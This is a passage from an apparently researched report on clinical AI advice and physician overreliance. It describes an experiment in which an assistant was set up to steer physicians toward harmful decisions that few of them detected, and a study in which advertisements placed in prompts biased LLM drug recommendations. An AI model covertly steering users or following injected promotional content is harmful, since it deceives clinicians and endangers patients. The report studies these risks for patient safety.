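After statistical adjustment, the rates of harmful decisions differed by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a press account by Hudes, gives the two rates as 49.4% and 2.0%, which agree with the preprint's rounded figures. The physicians were in dialogue with the assistant, which gave it more than one chance to persuade them, although Hudes describes the task as written cases with advice attached.

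With steered advice, harmful decisions were spread less evenly across physicians than chance would predict. The 2,485 decisions come to about 11 per physician, or between five and six in each condition if the researchers divided them evenly. With aligned advice, a 2% rate of harmful decisions spread at random would give about 24 physicians at least one, and the actual number was 21, so those mistakes look randomly scattered. With steered advice, a 49% rate spread at random would leave only about six physicians with no harmful decision, but 35 had none. Either some physicians were much better at resisting the advice than others, or some had cases in which the harmful choice was easier to reject. Clinical experience gave no clear protection, so a hospital could not find the resistant physicians by picking its most senior staff.

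Few physicians realized that the assistant's advice was steered. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the steered assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 reported something unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. This matters for patient safety because a physician who thinks the assistant has made an ordinary mistake may correct it and trust the next answer, whereas one who suspects steering has reason to stop using the assistant and report it.

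### What the steered experiment leaves open

Like the first Pakistani trial, the experiment had no unaided condition. The aligned condition can't substitute for one, because its assistant was working towards answers that experts had already approved, which no ordinary product can do. The 47 points are therefore the difference between an assistant close to the best possible and a hostile one, and an ordinary assistant would presumably fall in between.

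An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests how low an unaided baseline could be. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave physicians four to six complex cases and withheld the AI's advice on one of them, chosen at random. Without advice, they picked an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. If the neurocritical cases were about as hard, then steered advice cut correct decisions by roughly half, and aligned advice raised them by more than steered advice lowered them. If specialists would have got 80% of the neurocritical decisions right unaided, then nearly all of the difference between the conditions came from harm done by steered advice. The sepsis figure comes from different patients and a different scoring system, so it can't be used to tell which of these is right.

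The experiment used anonymized cases and left out the pharmacists and nurses who might stop a harmful order on a ward, and the patient who might visibly get worse, so 49% is not an estimate of how often steered advice would harm someone. The researchers had also identified a harmful option to steer physicians toward in each decision, and much of routine care may offer fewer such options. Other differences could make physicians on a ward more likely to follow steered advice. Physicians in the experiment had no other patients to attend to and knew that someone was studying their decisions, and a physician who had relied on a good assistant for months might check it less.

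The physicians also had no warning that an assistant might work against them. A warning might help, and it would be easy to test by giving one to half of the participants. But general training about AI mistakes did not prevent a large loss in the first Pakistani trial. A warning about steering could also make physicians reject good advice, which would be a serious drawback if an aligned assistant really does bring them to 83%.

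### Advice that leans without anyone intending harm

Hospitals are more likely to encounter advice that favours somebody's interests than an assistant deliberately set up to injure patients. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports the view of Isaac Kohane, a specialist in biomedical informatics, that the deeper ethical problem lies in the stage of training when people teach a system how to respond and whose perspective to put first. At that stage the system can take on the priorities of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers.

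Advertising is a simpler case, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York have measured its effect. As Inc. Russia reports, they gave 12 LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 33 clinical scenarios, each with several possible treatments. Sometimes they placed an advertisement for one of the drugs before the clinical information. The advertisement described the drug but did not tell the model to recommend it. Across 258,559 answers, the models chose the drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share rose from zero to 100%. An early version of the study found an average shift of about 30 percentage points for Google's models, 11 for OpenAI's and two for Anthropic's.

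Most of the answers were still medically acceptable. The advertisements influenced the models' recommendations when guidelines allowed several treatments, but had no significant effect when they promoted drugs that were unproven or clearly worse. Only 29.9% of the longer answers mentioned the advertisement. A doctor who checked a recommendation influenced this way against the guidelines would find nothing wrong, and it might be appropriate for that patient. The harm, if any, would be higher costs or side effects that another drug would have avoided, spread over thousands of patients. The experiment tested only the models, so it does not show that doctors' prescriptions would change.

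### Comparing many patients

One doctor sees far too few recommendations to detect a shift of that size. Over ten patients, the AI would recommend the drug three or four times without the advertisement and about five times with it, and chance often produces a bigger difference. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift), a hospital that already knew the normal rate would need about 116 recommendations. If it also had to measure the normal rate, it would need about 240 from before the change and 240 after.

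An average can hide a distortion that affects only some patients, so numbers alone are not enough. In Jabbour's figures without heat maps, accuracy rises by 2.9 points when the model is unbiased and falls by 11.3 points when it is biased. If the model were biased only for patients over 80, and they made up 15% of admissions, overall accuracy would still rise by 0.8 points. A hospital that tracked only the overall figure would conclude that the tool was working. To find the problem, it would have to look at the over-80s separately, so it would need some reason to think of age.

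The comparison also needs a reliable record of each patient's actual condition. If doctors seldom tested a group for heart disease, a risk score that underestimates the disease in that group will look accurate when the hospital checks it against those doctors' records. A hospital audit can correct this bias only if it uses evidence that does not depend on whom the doctors chose to test, such as later heart attacks or a round of testing that includes everyone.

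A faster method is to give the system the same case twice with one detail changed. The Mount Sinai experiment did this with advertisements, and testers could also vary a patient's age, sex or insurer. The method requires no patients and no waiting for outcomes. If the answer changes, that is direct evidence that the detail influenced it, provided that the tester repeats each version often enough to rule out the model's ordinary variation. However, the tester has to guess which details matter and could easily miss an unexpected one, such as a priest.

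### Consulting an independent source

Checking an independent source is the only one of these layers that might help an individual patient in time. If the assistant steered a physician towards a harmful drug, the physician could look the drug up, ask a colleague or ask another AI system. This works when the recommended choice is clearly wrong, but it does little against the drug advertisements, because an independent source would agree that the recommended drug was acceptable.

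A second AI system may also lose its independence because of how the doctor asks the question. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that an AI's decisions shifted with the professional authority, institution and claimed record of the person giving an opinion, and with repeated pressure. A plausible opinion from a clinician could move the AI away from a correct decision, even when the researchers had fabricated that opinion to support a wrong answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, found that a doctor's opinion can also improve the AI's answer.

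A doctor who has accepted steered advice can therefore bias a second system when consulting it. If the doctor asks, "I plan to give this drug because of these findings; do you agree?", the second system receives the first system's argument with a physician's authority behind it. Giving the second system only the facts of the case and asking for its own recommendation should avoid much of this. Both points are inferences from the persuasion experiments. Testing them would require a trial in which physicians used a steered assistant and then consulted a second one, with half of them withholding their own opinion from the second.

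An automatic check would not depend on the doctor's phrasing. NYU Langone describes a proposed framework that runs separately from the medical LLM, on ordinary computers, and is meant to protect against misinformation. Such a check suits advice that contains false statements. But an assistant can also steer a physician by mentioning only the true facts that favour one choice, and a check on each statement would pass all of them.

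### Auditing the system's instructions

The neurocritical experiment used the same model in both conditions, so a hospital that had tested the model alone and found it excellent would not have learned which version its physicians would use. The hospital needs to examine the finished product, including the standing instructions that the vendor or the hospital has given the model.

There is good evidence that instructions change a model's choices. For example, in a Mount Sinai-led study reported in Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Neither that study nor the neurocritical experiment addressed whether an auditor could tell from reading a set of instructions that they would distort the advice. An order to cause harm would be obvious, but an instruction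 to "prefer cost-effective treatments" could be sensible policy or cause serious bias, depending on how the model applies it. The auditor would have to run cases with and without the instruction and compare the answers.

The source of the bias may not be in the instructions. In the advertising experiment, promotional material placed before the patient's details influenced the advice, though no instruction favoured the drug. An auditor would need to see everything the model receives with the case, and check again whenever the vendor changes any of it.

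## Unsafe sepsis advice at a simulated bedside, and learning from patient outcomes

The doctors in the Pakistani trials and the neurocritical experiment worked from anonymized or written cases. On a ward, doctors can also get evidence from the patient, such as a blood pressure that does not fit the recommended dose or a recovery the software did not predict. Intensive care doctors in a London simulation suite used such evidence well and stopped most dangerous recommendations. But in two online experiments, doctors kept relying on an AI's classification of patients even though the outcomes of 60 patients did not support it.

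### Fluids, vasopressors and dangerous doses

In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer receive enough blood. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluids until they bring no further improvement, then adding a vasopressor if the pressure is still too low. The best balance between the two is still in dispute. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) explains that excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart rhythm, and a patient with heart failure or kidney injury may tolerate less of either. Guidelines therefore cannot give the right dose for every patient.

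Researchers at Imperial College London built a system called the AI Clinician. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients and suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor, for each four-hour period.

Without an agreed correct dose, the group could not simply count the system's errors. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, instead defined four decisions that they considered obviously dangerous:

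- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated more than 10 litres

### Six patients in a simulated intensive care unit

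Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would stop advice of this kind. They wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure. Doctors from the college's critical care research group tried the cases beforehand, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

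All 38 participants were intensive care doctors, and about half had at least five years' experience in the field. Each entered a mock hospital room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. The doctors knew that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

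Each doctor saw six patients. After assessing a patient, the doctor chose doses for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The AI's recommendation then appeared, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, but the first patient's recommendation was always safe.

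The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. About 13 unsafe doses would have gone ahead, and about 44 of the 107 doses that doctors stopped were safe by the researchers' definition. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for senior help. The 29% for safe advice excludes such requests, so it is not comparable with the 92%. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of them, depending on how often they did both.

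Advice can also influence a doctor who rejects it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations in the weight of advice, which is how far doctors moved towards the AI's dose as a fraction of the gap. Giving both the same weight is risky because the same fraction means a larger change when the AI's dose is extreme. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour). The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these changes.

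### Colleagues, gaze and explanations

Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Counting these requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But no senior colleague gave an opinion in the simulation. The researchers assumed one would probably have rejected the unsafe dose, and on a real ward that colleague would also have to be available in time.

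In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the dose. The decision stood in 36 of the 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors who had stopped a dangerous dose then allowed it. No doctor switched from accepting a dose to stopping it, but only about six had accepted it initially, if these cases were typical. That is too few to show whether a nurse's objections can get a doctor to correct this mistake.

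The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. However, they did not look significantly more at the explanations on that screen, and they did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to investigate. One likely reason is that they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could see the conflict by comparing the AI's recommended dose with their own.

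The explanations could not have helped doctors much in spotting unsafe advice, because Nagendran and colleagues used the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. They included the predicted change in mortality and the data that had most influenced the recommendation, but nothing that pointed to the fault. With only 19 doctors, the study could also have missed a real difference in how much attention doctors gave the explanations.

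### When nobody agrees on the right dose

An AI that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something that most doctors would not do. Dangerous recommendations also depart from usual practice, and a doctor may be unable to tell the two apart. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Their experiment avoids it in the unsafe cases by using doses that nearly every specialist would reject. But the dilemma makes the 29% hard to interpret, because stopping the AI's safe doses was harmful if they were better than the doctors' own and good judgement if they were worse.

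The doctors' own doses could not settle the question, because they prescribed widely differing amounts for the same patient before they saw any advice. Hospital records vary as well. In the American records that Festor, Jia and colleagues examined, clinicians made the first of the four dangerous decisions in 54% of the entries in which blood pressure was very low. They may have been making a common mistake or tolerating a low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The records do not always include the reason. More than half of experienced clinicians' decisions can therefore count as dangerous in the cases covered by a rule that looks obviously right.

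When advice is less extreme, a panel of experts can supply a standard for judging it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, five sepsis experts scored every possible combination of fluid and vasopressor treatment for each case before 228 US physicians saw it. The AI was a real model, and its advice on these difficult cases was often poor. Always following its single recommendation would have led physicians to an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time, but physicians who received that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Physicians without advice did so 47.1% of the time, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

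Much of the improvement over the AI came from physicians who made small changes to its advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away, such as a little more fluid or a different vasopressor level, and these choices were far more often optimal than those further away. The London simulation's question about stopping a dose could not measure this kind of correction. But physicians with the AI also chose its exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

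Expert panels do not remove the dilemma, because an AI that was better than the five experts would still get a low score. Patient outcomes are the only independent evidence, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that a patient with sepsis can do badly even after an optimal decision. Learning from outcomes therefore requires comparing many patients.

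### Sixty patients and a false classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors can learn in this way. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed the answers of 223 people who said they were physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The participants imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug of unproven effectiveness.

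Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In reality, the labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In Experiment 2, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

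At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each group. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Mean effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drug works | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: drug works | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
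| 2: drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The false labels would have harmed patients in both experiments. In Experiment 1, each physician treated about ten fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group than in the other group. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients. In Experiment 2, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients. On a real ward, those patients might have missed an effective treatment.

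The physicians in Experiment 1 also gave the AI an average reliability rating of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it higher did not follow its labels significantly more. A hospital therefore could not assume that doctors who express doubts about a tool are resisting its mistakes. Vinas and colleagues did not repeat the reliability question in Experiment 2.

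### What the recoveries could teach

In Experiment 1, the physicians' own decisions made the false labels look true. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of patients in the high-sensitivity group recovered, compared with 48% in the low-sensitivity group. The only reason for this gap was that more patients in the high-sensitivity group received the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, whose recovery rate was 70% in both.

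This cannot explain Experiment 2, where 70% of patients in each group recovered whether or not they were treated, yet the ratings differed by 20 points. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overestimate a treatment when they give it often and recoveries are common, because they see many patients who took it and got better. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more of the low-sensitivity group also rated the drug as more effective for that group, although they may have treated more patients because they already believed in the drug. Some physicians may also have rated how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway, which would fit the two ratings for the high-sensitivity group, both close to 70.

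Sixty patients are also a small sample. At the average rates in Experiment 1, a physician treated about 27 patients labelled high-sensitivity and 17 labelled low-sensitivity. With groups that small, observed recovery rates can easily differ by 20 percentage points or more by chance, even if the true rates are identical. Even a physician who analysed the results perfectly could not have ruled out a modest real difference in sensitivity, and one who started with reasonable confidence in the AI had grounds to keep some of it.

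The evidence against the useless drug was stronger. In Experiment 2, the average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which makes a benefit much above 25 percentage points unlikely. The mean ratings of 47 and 68 are well above that, if the physicians understood the scale as the researchers did.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. The researchers argue that the effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries, but this argument is more convincing for Experiment 2 than for Experiment 1. No group in the experiments saw labels from a person or labels without a stated source. In an earlier study by the same team, labels not presented as AI output misled members of the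 public in a similar way, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

### From the experiments to the ward

The intensive care doctors could recognise a bad recommendation from a single patient because they knew from years of practice roughly what dose to expect. The online physicians had no such expectation for an invented drug. They also could not identify the false labels from a single patient, since a patient with low sensitivity might recover by luck and one with high sensitivity might not recover.

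The simulation gives good reason to think that intensive care doctors who have examined a patient and settled on a dose will usually notice a plainly dangerous alternative. It gives less reason to think they would notice a borderline one, because Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe advice extreme to find the lowest rate at which doctors would let dangerous advice through. The participants also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. A ward would be safer in one respect, because doctors there usually set a target blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the drugs, so the nurse has a chance to notice a dose driving the pressure too high.

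Being able to question a patient does not reliably expose subtler errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 cases when they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance, and since doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, many who appear to have followed the AI might have gone wrong anyway.

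The online experiments cannot show how often real doctors would believe a false classification, because doctors know the diseases they treat and can read the patient's history. But outcomes are harder to learn from on a ward than in the experiments. They may appear days later, when another doctor is on duty, and the sickest patients often receive the most treatment, which can make an effective drug look harmful. A hospital should therefore not expect its doctors to discover through experience that a classification is wrong.

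The hospital could make the same mistake with its own records. Auditors who compared recovery rates by label in Experiment 1 would have found 65% against 48% and approved the AI. To avoid the mistake, they would have to compare patients who received the same treatment, which is possible only if some doctors ignore the label. If every doctor had always followed the AI, no patient in the low-sensitivity group would have received the drug, and the records could not have shown that the drug worked for that group.

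## When advice appears and whether it is explained

In the London simulation, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, while the online physicians saw the AI's label before deciding whether to treat. A hospital setting up a CDS tool can choose either order, and whether the tool explains its advice, without needing a better AI. The usual hope is that committing first keeps clinicians' judgement independent and that explanations help them spot bad advice. There is some evidence that asking clinicians to commit first helps, although it has a drawback, and much less evidence that explanations help them catch errors.

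### Four displays for a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both settings in one experiment. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department. Each participant diagnosed 12 photographs of skin and saw one of four displays, assigned at random:

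- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation
- the diagnosis with a heat map of the photograph
- the diagnosis with similar photographs that had the same label
- the diagnosis with a short written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images

Some participants diagnosed each photograph alone and then again with the AI. The others saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered their diagnosis after it was hidden.

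The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 moles were harmless or were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. For every participant, the AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12. With its help, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. They recognised more of the harmless moles but found hardly any more melanomas.

| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
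|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. An explanation that helped people judge the advice would have improved results when the AI was right without worsening them when it was wrong. The written explanation seems simply to have made people follow the AI more. Compared with the diagnosis alone, it significantly widened the gap in results between right and wrong advice, although the separate differences for right and wrong advice could each be due to chance.

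A hospital that tests only average accuracy could easily miss this problem. On these figures, the written explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. It therefore raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3), even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors with it.

The study's setup helps explain the result. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers told GPT-4V only to give reasons for it, so GPT-4V justified wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. In one case it listed signs of melanoma, including asymmetry, in a harmless mole. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. An LLM told to give the evidence for and against a diagnosis might have been more useful, but the experiment did not test this.

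### How far the physicians resisted wrong advice

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph with no patient history. The software offered 445 skin diseases as they typed. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the photographs. Without it, the physicians' leading diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and with it their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever display they saw.

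Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the study, reports that wrong advice did not lead clinicians into error. The scores fit that description, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. They received wrong advice on about 380 photographs. If these were as hard as the rest, the physicians would have diagnosed only 44 correctly unaided, and only those diagnoses could get worse. Xu and colleagues also report the resistance to wrong advice for physicians who diagnosed first. If these physicians were half of the total, about 22 such cases remain, divided among four displays. With so few cases, the study could have missed a large effect.

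Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference in this task. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would lose no accuracy. The lay participants had only two possible answers, so switching to the AI's wrong answer always meant giving up the correct one. The same tendency to follow the AI would therefore look much stronger in the lay group. The result does not contradict the neurocritical experiment, where specialists had more correct decisions to lose and faced persuasion from a conversational assistant.

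To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same photographs as the physicians. The students were more often "deferential" than the physicians, meaning that they were right only on photographs the AI also got right, by an adjusted 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But this definition also includes people who ignored the AI and did not know the answer. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would, about three times in four, be wrong on every one of the two or three photographs the AI got wrong. The definition also partly explains why deferential participants performed worse unaided, since people who don't know the answers are more likely to meet it. Experience probably protects clinicians to some extent, but this study cannot show how much.

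Written explanations improved the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the diagnosis alone. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures from the published version and notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could strengthen the next layer, because a physician who recognises a doubtful diagnosis can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

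Confidence is useful only if it rises and falls with accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident and more trusting when AI advice came with explanations than when it came alone. A hospital should not take that as evidence of safety, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also increase confidence and trust.

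### Explanations that are quick to check

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the skin study, because a person checking a claim that a mole has an irregular border has to judge the border, which is much of the original task.

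The experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* used tasks in which checking is easier. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and received an AI suggestion with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations were meant to make participants work out the rest. They reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. When a whole path is laid out, a person can add up its length without searching for the path again.

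Some clinical advice can be made checkable in this way. For the woman with pneumonia, the display can show the date of the kidney test beside the dose. A clinician could check the reason "Dose appropriate for this patient's infection" only by choosing the dose again. A useful explanation states the facts the advice depends on, with their dates and sources. Such explanations would help little with image diagnosis, where the evidence is the appearance of the image itself, as with the heat maps of the biased X-ray model.

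### Does it matter who goes first?

In the skin study, the order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Accuracy differed by 0.5 percentage points among lay participants and 2.0 points among physicians, and either difference could be due to chance. More people were deferential when the AI went first, but the average increase of 8.4 points among lay participants was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents the order as almost as important as the user's expertise, but the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19 each, so a 19-point increase represents three or four people.

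*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers. The system could also compare the two analyses, show where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

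| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the 43 physicians' score before they saw the AI, so their improvement of 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) includes anything they would have gained from a second look at the case. Overall scores differed by 3.0 points between the two orders (−1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

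A likely reason is that the AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so following it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, and the trial can't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. The closest evidence comes from the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The gains were also larger, totaling 102 points, compared with 13 lost, on a scale of four points per case.

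That count was possible only because the physicians had recorded an answer before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital that did the same would know when its AI had changed a clinician's mind, and could later check whether the change was right. If clinicians saw the advice first, the hospital would have a record of only their final decision.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier US trial by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary ChatGPT did not significantly improve performance. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the collaborative design. But only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. They also told physicians to paste in the whole case, which may account for much of the improvement.

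### When the clinician's answer influences the AI

Asking the physician to answer first protects the physician's judgement from the AI, but the physician's answers may then influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, 29 in which the physician answered first and 29 in which the AI did. The researchers had explicitly told the model to disregard the physician's answers when making its own list. Even so, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

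The contrast may exaggerate the effect. Physicians in the AI-first group had seen the AI's five diagnoses before writing their own three, so complete overlap in only 3% of cases is surprisingly low. These physicians may have deliberately looked for diagnoses the AI had left out. A cleaner test would give the model the same case with and without a physician's answers. The persuasion experiments by Zhu and colleagues did something similar and also found that a clinician's opinion can influence an AI, so the effect itself is credible.

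This weakens the AI as a second opinion. A physician who has missed a diagnosis needs the AI to suggest something new, and an AI that repeats the physician's own list offers false reassurance. As when a doctor consults a second AI system, the remedy is to give the AI only the facts of the case. The software could do this automatically and show the AI's answer after the physician has committed to one. This would keep the physician's answers from reaching the model, though the trial did not test it.

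### Ten seconds per image

Clinicians often have little time to form a judgement of their own. Rosbach and colleagues simulated this time pressure in their pathology experiment by setting a 10-second countdown for half of the 20 images. Without AI, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

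The AI improved the average estimate but not the classification that determines whether a sample is suitable for testing. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% cancer cells, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. Across 560 AI-assisted judgements, experts switched from a correct classification to the AI's wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong classification to the AI's correct one 29 times. If an expert wrongly places a sample above the threshold, the laboratory may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

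The 7% rate of overturned judgements, which comes from the 38 cases, understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because its denominator includes judgements in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. On the other hand, some experts would have changed their answers between the two sessions even without advice. The two-week gap also means the experiment cannot show whether an estimate made moments before the advice appeared would have protected them.

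The experts gave bad advice less weight but did not ignore it. In the statistical model, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The countdown increased reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from zero to one. There is weaker evidence that it made the resulting mistakes larger. The average error in overturned judgements was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so this difference could be due to chance.

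Time pressure can also have the opposite effect. *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that physicians under pressure are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes to the patient's detriment. The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A pathologist with ten seconds to estimate a percentage can answer most quickly by using the AI's number, while a doctor who already has a plan can respond most quickly by ignoring the advice. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a normal working day, which comes from the number of patients or samples still waiting.

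### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking for a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. An AI tool can also delay showing information or ask the user why its suggestion might be wrong.

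*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs and found that they could reduce overreliance on AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. In hospitals, busy clinicians may look for ways around a display they dislike, and those least inclined to check the advice would benefit least.

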